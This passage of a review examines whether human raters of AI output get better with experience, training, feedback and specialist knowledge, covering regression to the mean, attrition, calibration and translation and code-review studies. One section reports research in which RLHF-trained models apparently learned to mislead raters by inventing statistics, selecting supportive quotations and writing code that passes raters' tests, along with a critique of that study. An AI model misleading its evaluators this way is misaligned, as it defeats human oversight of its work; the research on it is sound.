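*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis that covers the same experiment, treats the drop in time per statement within a session as a sign that workers learned to judge more efficiently. It also suggests that rushing may have lowered quality in the later rounds. Workers could have sped up for either reason, so the shorter times are poor evidence of learning.

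Even the "new" workers were a selected group. Of the 1,317 people who started the task over the four months, about half abandoned it and roughly a fifth failed the quality checks, so only the remaining 400 were counted.

### Why raters seem to decline after a good test

Scores on an entry test depend on luck as well as ability. Suppose the 100 raters from the opening example take a 20-item test and the developer admits those who get at least 18 right. On average, about 34 of the better half and 2 of the worse half will pass. Those who pass will average about 94% on the test, but their true accuracy averages 89%. Once they start work, their accuracy will appear to fall by five points, although nobody has got worse.

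This is regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed in the nineteenth century that very tall parents tended to have children shorter than themselves. A high score is more likely than an average one to include good luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next measurement. Scores fall further when the test is noisier. *Regressive research*, a critique of studies of unconscious thought, considers the extreme case of a test that works like a coin toss. The people it selects differ from the others only in luck, so their later results fall all the way back to the group's average.

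Low scores can create the opposite false impression, that retraining worked. If a manager sends raters for retraining after their worst week, most of them will do better the following week with or without the course. To tell whether the course helped, the manager needs to compare them with similar raters who had an equally bad week but no retraining.

The developer can solve much of the problem by testing raters twice before work begins, using one test to decide whom to admit and the other as the starting point for measuring change. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, which discusses trials of pain treatments, similarly recommends repeated measurements before treatment because patients may happen to join a trial during a flare-up.

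### Remedies and their weaknesses

A within-rater comparison removes the effect of each rater's personal level, so in the opening example it would correctly show no change among those who stayed. But it doesn't remove the date effect or any change in item difficulty, and it covers only people who stay long enough to produce late work. If half of a developer's raters improve by ten points and the other half don't improve and quit, a within-rater comparison would show a gain of ten points, whereas a new recruit should expect a gain of five on average.

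A researcher can instead follow a fixed panel of raters who are present throughout the study, so that the average doesn't change merely because the group's membership does. But the panel still includes only people who stayed, and they may have passed a different entry test from the people the developer is hiring now.

Giving raters the same items at the start and the end keeps difficulty constant. If the items are saved outputs from one model, they also stay the same when newer models change. But a rater who repeats an old answer from memory may conceal learning, and one who has since looked up the correct answer may exaggerate it. Khan and colleagues never gave a judge the same question twice, or even two questions about the same story, which left them with only 200 usable questions. Two matched sets of items avoid this memory problem if half of the raters start with one set and half with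 the other. Even then, skill at finding an old model's mistakes may not carry over to a new model.

Medical researchers sometimes use a crossover design, in which each patient receives both the treatment and the alternative, with a break in between. According to the paper on pain trials, this is often impractical when a treatment has lasting effects. Learning is meant to last, so a rater cannot become untrained again for the second half of an experiment.

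Random assignment to training provides stronger evidence. If chance decides who takes a course, the two groups will have similar abilities, work on similar items and face the same models. However, the comparison shows the effect of the course, not of tenure, and the groups remain comparable only if similar people stay in both.

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, showed how badly attrition can distort a comparison. In online versions of standard psychology experiments, 30% to 50% of participants quit, and the rate depended on which version of the task they received. In one experiment, participants had to imagine applying either eyeliner or aftershave. According to Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, those who finished the eyeliner task weighed about 23 pounds less than those who finished the aftershave task. Women made up 43% of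 the first group and 30% of the second, because many participants had quit after seeing what they had to write about. That difference seems too small to explain all 23 pounds, so chance or other differences between the groups probably contributed.

In another experiment, Zhou and Fishbach got a plausible but false result because of dropout. They asked 198 people for their position on gun control, asked half of them to explain it in writing, and then asked for their position again. Of those asked to write an explanation, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody in the other group did. As a result, writing an explanation appeared to make people more favourable to gun control.

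A demanding course could do the same to raters. If it drove away 20 of the weaker half in the opening example and none of the better half, the trained group's average would rise from 80% to 82.5% even if nobody learned anything. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by telling participants in advance why finishing mattered and having them write out a promise to answer open-ended questions. Developers could easily copy what Collins describes as two simple instructions, but half the original dropout is still enough to distort a small effect.

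Researchers can check for selection by comparing leavers with stayers at equal tenure. In the opening example, the people who later stayed would average 86% in their first month and those who later left 74%, before anyone had time to learn. Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen (2009), in *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made*, made this kind of comparison among Wikipedia's contributors and found that committed editors did a different amount of work from the others from their first day. On many measures of activity, they started intensely, tailed off a little and then stayed at a fairly high level. A study that compared only established editors with newcomers could easily have attributed the established editors' activity to experience. This first-day difference is in the amount of work, however, and the quality of their edits may have improved later.

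Comparing the early work of raters who left and raters who stayed also has weaknesses. A rater's first few items give a noisy score, and some people probably leave after an unlucky run of rejected work, which makes leavers look worse than they are. The comparison also can't show how much the leavers would have improved if they had stayed.

When some raters have left, a researcher can bound the full group's average accuracy by assuming the lowest and highest plausible accuracy for those who are missing. In the opening example, half of the raters left, and the stayers average 86%. If the leavers would now be anywhere between 60% and 90% accurate, the full group's average lies between 73% and 88%. It started at 80%, so accuracy could have fallen or risen. The width of the bounds is the share of raters missing multiplied by the range of plausible accuracy, here 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. With 5% missing,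 the width would be only 1.5 points, so bounds are most useful when few raters have left.

### A study that would isolate learning

A large developer could combine these remedies to measure how tenure affects preference raters. It would recruit 600 people at the same time, through the same entry test, and give all of them a second test that doesn't affect admission. It would group them by their second-test scores and, within each group, randomly choose half to start work immediately and half to start three months later.

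The random start date is the most important part. After three months, both halves would take a final test on the same day. One half would have three months' tenure and the other none, but they would have passed the same screening and would face the same models. The difference between their scores would therefore estimate learning alone. People in the waiting group might rate for another company in the meantime, so the developer would have to pay them to wait or at least record what other work they did.

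Most pairs in the final test would include one answer with a known error, and people outside the rater group would supply the gold labels. Half of the pairs would come from a saved older model and half from a current one, to show whether any skill carried over between models. Some pairs should contain two sound answers, so the developer could count false alarms as well as misses. Raters would get no feedback on their choices during the three months, since the study would otherwise also measure the effect of feedback.

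The developer would also have to keep weak raters on, because dismissing them would recreate the selection problem that the study is meant to avoid. It could still leave their labels out of its training data. It would offer raters who quit a generous payment to come back for the final test.

If these raters varied as much in ability as those in the opening example and each judged 100 test pairs, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 percentage points. But if a tenth of the working group missed the final test, and the missing raters' accuracy could be anywhere between 60% and 90%, the group's average could fall anywhere in a three-point range. The developer would probably learn more by tracking down the missing raters than by recruiting another hundred.

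## What training and feedback add

Time on the task alone seems to do little for raters' accuracy, but developers can also tell raters what to look for, show them solved examples, or correct their mistakes. Few studies have tested these methods on preference raters. Most of the evidence below comes from linguistic annotation, crowd work and experiments on recognising AI-written text, plus a few small studies in which trained people rated language model output.

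### Rules, examples and corrections

Suppose a developer wants raters to catch legal answers that give the wrong notice period for ending a lease. The developer can instruct them to check every notice period against the statute, and raters who had never thought of checking can start at once. But the instruction doesn't settle hard cases, such as an answer that gives the right period for a different kind of tenancy. A worked example shows raters whether to count such an answer as wrong.

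Raters won't learn from either method that their own strategy is bad. A rater who trusts any answer with a precise-looking citation may keep doing so for ten thousand comparisons. Feedback can break the habit only if someone knows which of the rater's judgements were wrong.

Someone also has to put the rule into words before it can be taught through instructions, and skilled people often can't. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then turned the cues into a course for new nurses. A developer could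 try the same with raters who are unusually good at catching errors.

### When practice produces skill

Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Klein, who had long studied fire commanders whose intuition worked, expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They argue that skilled intuition requires an environment with cues that reliably go with the outcome, and a real opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

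Kahneman and Klein draw on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and psychiatrists. A person can also be skilled at only part of a job. Auditors, for example, may read accounts receivable well but do much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Oversight tasks differ just as much. The following is a rough sorting of some common ones:

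| Task | Regular cues? | Prompt, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether code works | Yes | Yes, if there are good tests to run |
| Checking a factual answer | Usually | Yes, if someone looks up the answer |
| Judging legal or medical advice | In part | Rarely, because results come late and to someone else |
| Choosing the more helpful of two answers | In part | Often there is no agreed answer |
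| Making a model break its rules | Yes, until the developer patches it | Yes on whether the model complied, less so on how much harm could follow |

Questions about a story also meet both conditions when the answers are known, so Khan and colleagues could show their debate judges the correct answers during a week of practice. Ordinary preference rating mostly lacks such feedback. It may also be less regular, since developers keep replacing the models, and Shanteau found that expertise develops more easily when the material stays the same.

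Feedback can also mislead, as it does in what Kahneman and Klein, borrowing a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call "wicked environments." Hogarth's best example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked out. A rater would be in a similar position if a manager returned only the labels that differed from the majority's. A rater who adopted the majority's mistakes would get fewer labels back and appear to improve.

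People can't easily tell by introspection whether they have acquired a skill. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate. If raters respond to statistics in the same way, a monthly accuracy score may change their judgement less than corrections on particular items would.

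### Training and agreement in linguistic annotation

The broadest evidence on training comes from *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011), a meta-analysis of 346 agreement figures from 96 studies. The annotators chose which sense of a word a text used, transcribed speech sounds, or marked features such as intonation. Bayerl and Paul classed training as intensive if it lasted two days or more or if the original researchers called it extensive, and as light if it lasted a day or less.

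| Annotators | Average agreement | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive training | 86% | 5 |
| Light training | 75% | 7 |
| No training | 70% | 11 |
| Experts | 81% | 36 |
| Novices | 81% | 18 |

The table isn't enough to conclude that a developer should hire novices and train them hard. The "novices" were mostly linguistics students, who already knew a good deal about language. Experts also had an advantage in choosing word senses, where they agreed 88% of the time, compared with 73% for novices.

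The figures for training also come from different projects, with different material and different numbers of categories. The pattern is less consistent when similar tasks are compared. Among people transcribing speech sounds, agreement was 78% with intensive training, 67% with light training and 26% with none, but the 26% is based on only three figures. Among people marking intonation and similar features, agreement was 93% with intensive training and 83% with light training, which was no better than with no training. There was too little data on word senses to find an effect. There were only five studies of intensive training in all, so one unusually careful project could move the average a lot.

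Such projects may be careful in other ways too. Annotators preparing data for software agreed 86% of the time on average, compared with 74% in studies of reliability, which often used untrained people. Bayerl and Paul suspect that teams work on agreement until it reaches the level their field expects. A team that needs high agreement will probably train its annotators for longer, write a clearer guideline and discard bad data, and the meta-analysis can't separate the effects of these steps.

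Even if the training caused all of the gain, it was a gain in agreement, which can rise because annotators learn to label correctly or because they all learn the same mistake. Among people marking intonation and similar features, experts agreed with one another 87% of the time, and so did novices, but mixed groups agreed only 78% of the time, so each group was evidently consistent in its own way.

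The benefit may not last, either. Bayerl and Paul cite earlier research in which the effects of training on language proficiency ratings seemed to fade. They also cite a study of nasal speech in which experienced listeners, trained or not, were more reliable than newly trained inexperienced listeners. They recommend regular retraining. Davis's English teachers, however, kept moving closer to the reference scores over three sessions after their training.

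### Learning to recognise AI-written text

Experiments on telling AI text from human text avoid the problem with agreement, because the researchers know who wrote each passage. These experiments show how brief training and repeated feedback affect accuracy and confidence, although spotting an AI author is a different task from spotting a bad answer.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) first asked untrained Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Many relied on spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well.

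The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short trainings before they judged five passages each. One group read instructions on which features were useful (repetition, factual errors) and which were misleading (grammar, style). A second group practised on three passages and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. A third practised on three pairs, each with one human and one AI passage, and also saw the answers. The table averages the results over the three kinds of text. The column on human texts is calculated from the published figures, using the fact that half of the passages were by GPT-3.

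| Training | Accuracy | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly called AI | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Paired examples | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

Only the gain from single examples was statistically significant, and only when stories, news and recipes were pooled. The paired examples seem mainly to have made people more suspicious. People caught 14 or 15 percentage points more of the AI texts, but also mislabeled about 10 points more of the human texts as AI.

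The examples did change what people looked at. In samples of 150 comments, the share about content doubled from 25% to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. This shift was sensible, but it was not enough to make people good at the task. Workers were not randomly assigned to training. The untrained workers had taken part in an earlier experiment, so differences of two or three points could also come from who signed up.

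Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, got a clearer result with a simpler method. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, with each passage about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, but the original author wrote one and GPT-4o wrote the other. Participants said which passage was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the correct answer after every pair or only a total at the end.

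People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and people without it 55.4%. Only those with feedback improved as they went along. In the researchers' statistical model, each trial multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05 for the feedback group. At that rate, someone who started at 60% would reach about 72% after ten more trials.

Participants tended to start by assuming that the more readable passage was the human one, although they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. A few people without feedback were wrong almost consistently, which is unlikely to result from guessing and suggests that they were applying a wrong rule. Nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern. Feedback weakened the assumption about readability but did not remove it. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when the human passage was the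 more readable one, and with feedback they were still more than three times as high.

The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 out of 7. But people without feedback were right less than half of the time when they were most certain, while people with feedback were mostly right when they were certain. The link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was weak enough that it could be due to chance, so the evidence for good calibration with feedback is weaker than the evidence for harm without it.

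### Why three examples did less than seventeen

Two of the trainings by Clark and colleagues included feedback, so the presence of feedback alone can't explain the difference, but the amount probably explains at least part of it. If a person's rule for spotting AI text is right only 40% of the time, it still has a 35% chance of being right on at least two of three practice items and looking like a good rule. On 17 items, it has a 20% chance of being right more often than not. Three corrections are too few to discredit a bad strategy, and the workers received no feedback after that.

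The types of training also affected confidence differently. Three solved examples raised the share of "definitely" answers by about 14 percentage points and accuracy by about 5. Continuing feedback improved answers without changing average confidence. A preference rater who sees a few solved cases in a short induction and then gets no feedback is in much the same position as Clark's workers, and might become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

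Other differences between the experiments matter too. Comparing two passages is easier than judging one alone. Milička and colleagues recruited mainly students and volunteers from a university's participant pool, who may have cared more about the task than Mechanical Turk workers. They also let people find their own cues, whereas Clark and colleagues explained which features to use. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

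The gain from feedback may also be narrower than it looks. A single model wrote all the AI passages in the Czech experiment, and the whole thing took one session, so people may have learned GPT-4o's habits in Czech and forgotten them a week later. The feedback group also saw a running success rate, which could have kept them trying. How often people used AI in daily life made no detectable difference. (Some untrained people do detect AI text very well, but they are heavy users of a particular kind.)

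### Checking one's own work

Expert feedback on every item is expensive. *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) tested self-assessment as a cheaper alternative, using Mechanical Turk workers who each wrote six product reviews. One group got no feedback. A second graded each of their own reviews against a checklist, which asked, for example, whether they had compared the product with others. For the third, an expert assessed each review on the same checklist and added comments while the worker wrote the next one. The worker saw the assessment after finishing that next review.

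The expert, who did not know which group a review came from, scored the reviews from 1 to 9. The average was 5.69 with no assessment, 6.01 with expert feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, so expert feedback had no clear advantage in quality over self-assessment. Ratings from several hundred other crowd workers did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

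Attrition makes these averages hard to trust. The dropout rate was 47% with no assessment, 61% with expert feedback and 78% with self-assessment, and the final comparison included only 20 self-assessors. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that weaker workers may have left once they realised someone would judge their work. The trend within each worker's reviews is better evidence. Self-assessors gained about a quarter of a point with each review, while people without assessment did not improve. Dropout could still have affected this trend if workers who were improving were more likely to stay.

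Clark and colleagues had the same problem with a more demanding course that required workers to rewrite AI text to make it seem more human. Fewer than 30% of the workers stayed, and the researchers abandoned the course.

Self-assessment improved workers' reviews but was a poor measure of their quality, since workers scored their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did. A developer could therefore ask raters to check their judgements against a list without relying on the scores they give themselves. It is unclear whether this would help people judge text as much as it helped them write it.

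A second look can also help raters who need no further instruction. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators, who regularly mark errors in machine translations, review finished annotations. When they reviewed their own, they deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. Because these translators already knew the rules, their results suggest that some of what looks like a lack of skill in raters may be a lack of time.

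Second looks also made separate groups of translators agree more often on which of two translations was better. For English to German, agreement rose from about 57% to as much as 66%. But translators who review somebody else's work may adopt that person's mistakes. When Riley and colleagues planted false errors among the real ones, the typical translator left only about one in ten of them in place, though one translator accepted 79%.

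### Calibration sessions

Teams that rate model output often hold calibration sessions, in which raters score the same few items separately, compare scores, discuss differences and agree on how to read the rubric. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, a 2026 study comparing teaching assistants' and language models' feedback on students' programming answers, describes a typical procedure. Three raters completed three calibration rounds of 20 items each, without knowing which feedback came from a model, and then scored the rest independently. The raters were three of the paper's authors, so they presumably knew the rubric better than a hired rater would.

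Calibration seems to work better for some questions than for others. For *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two raters with knowledge of the field trained on 30 examples of comments to trainee surgeons and then scored 30 new ones. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.79 on whether a comment was encouraging and 0.44 on whether it was timely. Both figures are imprecise because the raters scored so few comments, but discussion can plausibly settle what counts as encouragement more easily than when a surgeon should have spoken.

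The most discouraging result comes from a task close to real safety work. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three psychiatrists with similar professional training rate 360 language model replies to messages about mental health, using a calibrated eight-factor rubric. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when ratings differ because of the replies and near 0 when they differ because of the raters or noise. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm.

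In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings through different ideas of good care, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or sensitivity to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not remove such disagreement. They may well be right, but their study had no uncalibrated group, so it can't show whether calibration had no effect or raised agreement from an even lower level. With only three raters, one person with unusual views could lower the agreement figures substantially. The psychiatrists also never learned how a real patient would have fared after reading a reply, so they got none of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

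Nobody appears to have randomly assigned raters of model output to attend or skip a calibration session, then measured everyone's accuracy against an independent standard. Without such a trial, developers who hold these sessions are largely assuming that they work.

### Learning the answer key

If a developer had ordered all the psychiatrists to put safety first, their ratings would have been more consistent, but only because the developer had decided the question for them. Much rater training does something similar in a less obvious way.

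*Help Me Write a Story* (2025) found that people needed special training to rate the feedback that language models gave on stories. Recruits read detailed instructions and examples, then took a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. The researchers kept checking agreement and working times after every batch, and had other people redo about 360 responses. The quiz measured how closely recruits agreed with the experts, so it could not detect a mistake that the experts shared. Personnel psychologists train managers to appraise staff in much the same way. The managers practise on sample performances and compare their scores with a panel's.

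A simple example shows how feedback can go wrong. Suppose raters judge whether answers are sound, and the guideline writer has a mistaken belief that makes the gold label wrong on 10% of items. A novice is right 80% of the time and a specialist 95%, and their errors are independent of the writer's. At first, the novice matches the gold labels on 74% of items and the specialist on 86%. Both then get prompt, clear feedback until they match every label.

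The novice's true accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, while the specialist's has fallen from 95% to 90%. The developer's dashboard shows that both have improved to a perfect score, and the data no longer contain the specialist's knowledge of the author's mistake. Annotators can learn a consistent error as easily as a correct rule. Random slips in the gold labels would do less damage because they have no pattern to learn.

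Sometimes the developer wants raters to match the guideline's author. The company decides its own policy on swearing, for example, so raters should apply it even when they disagree with it. Problems arise when one guideline mixes rules like this with claims about the world, such as which medical advice is safe, and managers correct raters on both in the same way.

A developer can find out what raters have learned by testing them on items whose answers do not come from the guideline. These could be code that either runs or fails, facts in a public record, or cases that outside specialists have judged without seeing the guideline. If training raises scores on the gold labels but not on these items, the raters have learned to predict the author's answers. It would also help to let raters dispute a gold label and have someone other than its author decide the dispute. In the example, the specialist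 would have objected to almost all of the author's mistakes in the first week.

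## Subject knowledge and the detection of subtle errors

Specialist knowledge helps raters spot mistakes in a model's answers, as it does in a guideline, but it is not enough on its own to catch subtle errors. A subtle error is a flaw in an output that looks correct on a normal reading. Most people in the studies below judged AI output, mainly translations, code and medical answers. Few chose between pairs of chatbot answers, as preference raters do.

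### How a subtle error gets past a rater

In the lease example, suppose the model's answer gives the minimum notice period as one month when the law requires two. The error is in one sentence of a fluent, well-organised answer of thirty sentences. Before time runs out, the rater must realise that the notice period needs checking, check it correctly from memory or against a source, trust the result over a confidently worded answer, and mark the answer down.

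The chance of catching the error is the product of three chances:

P(caught) = P(noticed) × P(checked correctly, if noticed) × P(marked down, if checked correctly)

If these probabilities are 60%, 70% and 80%, the rater catches 34% of such errors. A property lawyer who checks correctly 95% of the time, but is no better at the other two steps, catches 46%. Even a lawyer who made no mistakes at the later two steps would miss the 40% of errors they didn't notice.

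Subject knowledge should help most with checking. It can also help people decide what to check, since a lawyer knows that notice periods are easy to get wrong. But specialists leave some things unchecked too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts tested a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check whether its citations were correct. The others came across wrong citations by accident.

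Professional experience also gives some protection against being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

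A hospital that tested these radiologists only with correct suggestions would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. But even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show whether the more experienced radiologists were harder to sway or better at reading mammograms. The suggestions were categories without reasons. A chatbot gives reasons, which may be more persuasive but also give a specialist something to check.

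### When looking things up is not enough

The clearest evidence that subject knowledge matters for checking comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search alone would not answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web freely.

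Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. Lack of time or search tools can't explain much of this gap, so the remaining explanations are mainly knowledge and perhaps motivation. But the questions were written to be hard for outsiders, so the gap is probably much larger than it would be for ordinary chatbot answers. GPQA also tested answering questions rather than checking answers, and a rater who can follow a model's reasoning may find an error in it without being able to solve the problem alone.

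Comparing specialists with outsiders on GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, would be circular because it includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders answered wrongly.

Specialists make mistakes on such material too. Their score rises only to 74% when questions they later identified as flawed are excluded. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited apparent failures by frontier models on six physics benchmarks. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the audited cases, and in many cases the model was right and the reference solution was wrong. A rater who accepts a correct answer to a hard question may therefore be marked as having missed an error because the gold label is wrong.

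The audit also shows that experts can still judge frontier models' physics well enough to overturn an answer key. It doesn't measure how many of the models' real errors experts would miss in routine rating, where nobody has told them that something may be wrong.

### Wrong answers that raters find convincing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to win raters' approval, which may make its wrong answers more convincing without making them less wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing Python programs.

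For the passages, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students by their own account. Given the passage and the model's argument, they had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

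The table shows the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but here an accepted wrong output counts as a miss.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Misses before training | Misses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval from raters of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
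| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the outputs became barely more correct. In the first of the three experiments, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The raters seemed to try at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on passages in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models invented statistics, picked quotations that supported their answers and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote.

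Subject knowledge could not have been much help to the raters who judged answers about passages. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read that, so in three minutes the raters could read perhaps a fifth of it. A more skilled programmer might have thought of better tests, but Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different abilities.

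Later work has cast doubt on the cause of the increase. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a blog post on the review, they say they do not question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

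This serious criticism makes the study weak evidence about what ordinary training does to models. The study is better evidence about raters, because the bugs were in the training and real people still accepted the wrong answers. Even before training, raters missed 30% to 47% of the wrong answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support for the worry that raters miss subtle errors. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, but on one benchmark it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The experiment measured what the model wrote, not how many errors raters missed.

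### Professional translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers have often had people with and without specialist training judge the same outputs. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites an earlier project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers rated machine translations more generously than professional translators did and edited them very little.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked both groups to score translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with the source text and the whole document on screen. People had written some of the translations, but the raters did not know which.

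| Translation | Crowd workers' score | Professionals' score |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, best human | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Chinese to English, best human | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English, best machine | 5.11 | 4.03 |

Professionals and crowd workers nearly agreed about the best human translation into German, but the professionals put it 1.21 points ahead of the best machine translation and the crowd workers only 0.20. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers slightly preferred one machine's translations to those of both human translators. They also ranked a human translator's deliberately free German translation fifth out of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

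Knowledge of translation probably explains much of this, but the groups differed in other ways. Six professionals per language pair each scored roughly 7,000 to 10,000 passages, so they gained a lot of experience with the task during the study, whereas the crowd work was spread over 276 people for German and 70 for Chinese. Three professionals scored each passage, but only one crowd worker did. Extra ratings make an average steadier but would not lower it by a whole point, though differences in pay and care might.

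Hiring people with the right background doesn't guarantee good data either. An official evaluation of the same German translations used a mix of researchers and translators, but its ranking matched poorly with the one Freitag and colleagues got by having professionals mark every error. The official evaluation had only about one usable rating for every two passages, so noise may explain some of the mismatch.

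A newer comparison, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), uses 600 English-to-Russian translations, most of them by AI systems. Professional translators and "assessors" marked the errors. The assessors were native Russian speakers with advanced English who were not required to have translation training, and they received the same instruction in the marking scheme as the professionals. The comparison also includes existing marks from a public evaluation campaign. Two professionals' marks served as the gold labels, and a third professional was scored against them.

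| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors found | Serious errors found | Same verdict on which translation is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, two translations side by side | 14 minutes | 46.8% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 5 minutes | 39.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 5 minutes | 31.8% | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| Public campaign | About 68 seconds | 12.3% | 26.6% | 42.7% |

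The last column is the closest to preference data. (The campaign's figure is below 50% probably because people who mark few errors often leave two translations tied.)

Professionals found 15 percentage points more of the errors than assessors who saw one translation at a time. But showing assessors two translations of the same text side by side, as the professionals saw them, halved that gap. This required no extra knowledge, and the assessments took slightly less time overall.

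The remaining 7.5 points can't all be due to knowledge. The professionals also spent more than twice as many hours in total, earned more, and had passed a demanding selection test. The translators studied by Riley and colleagues found many more errors when they reviewed their own work, so extra time alone could plausibly account for several points. The gold labels may also favour professionals, who share habits about what counts as an error. Price matters to developers too, and Popov and colleagues estimate that one pass over 10,000 translations costs $48,920 with professionals and $6,500 with assessors.

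Professionals also weren't more precise than the assessors. About 44% of their marks matched another professional's, compared with 46% or 47% of the assessors' marks. The professionals' advantage came from marking more of the errors, which suggests that they noticed more or looked for longer.

### Programmers and planted bugs

Raters can miss errors even when they have relevant experience, good tools and plenty of time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors then reviewed it (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). These reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline an item.

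Two AI critics reviewed the same code, and both caught substantially more of the planted bugs. One was ordinary ChatGPT and the other was CriticGPT, a model trained for the task. If anything, the test was biased against the critics, because the contractors who planted the bugs were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement.

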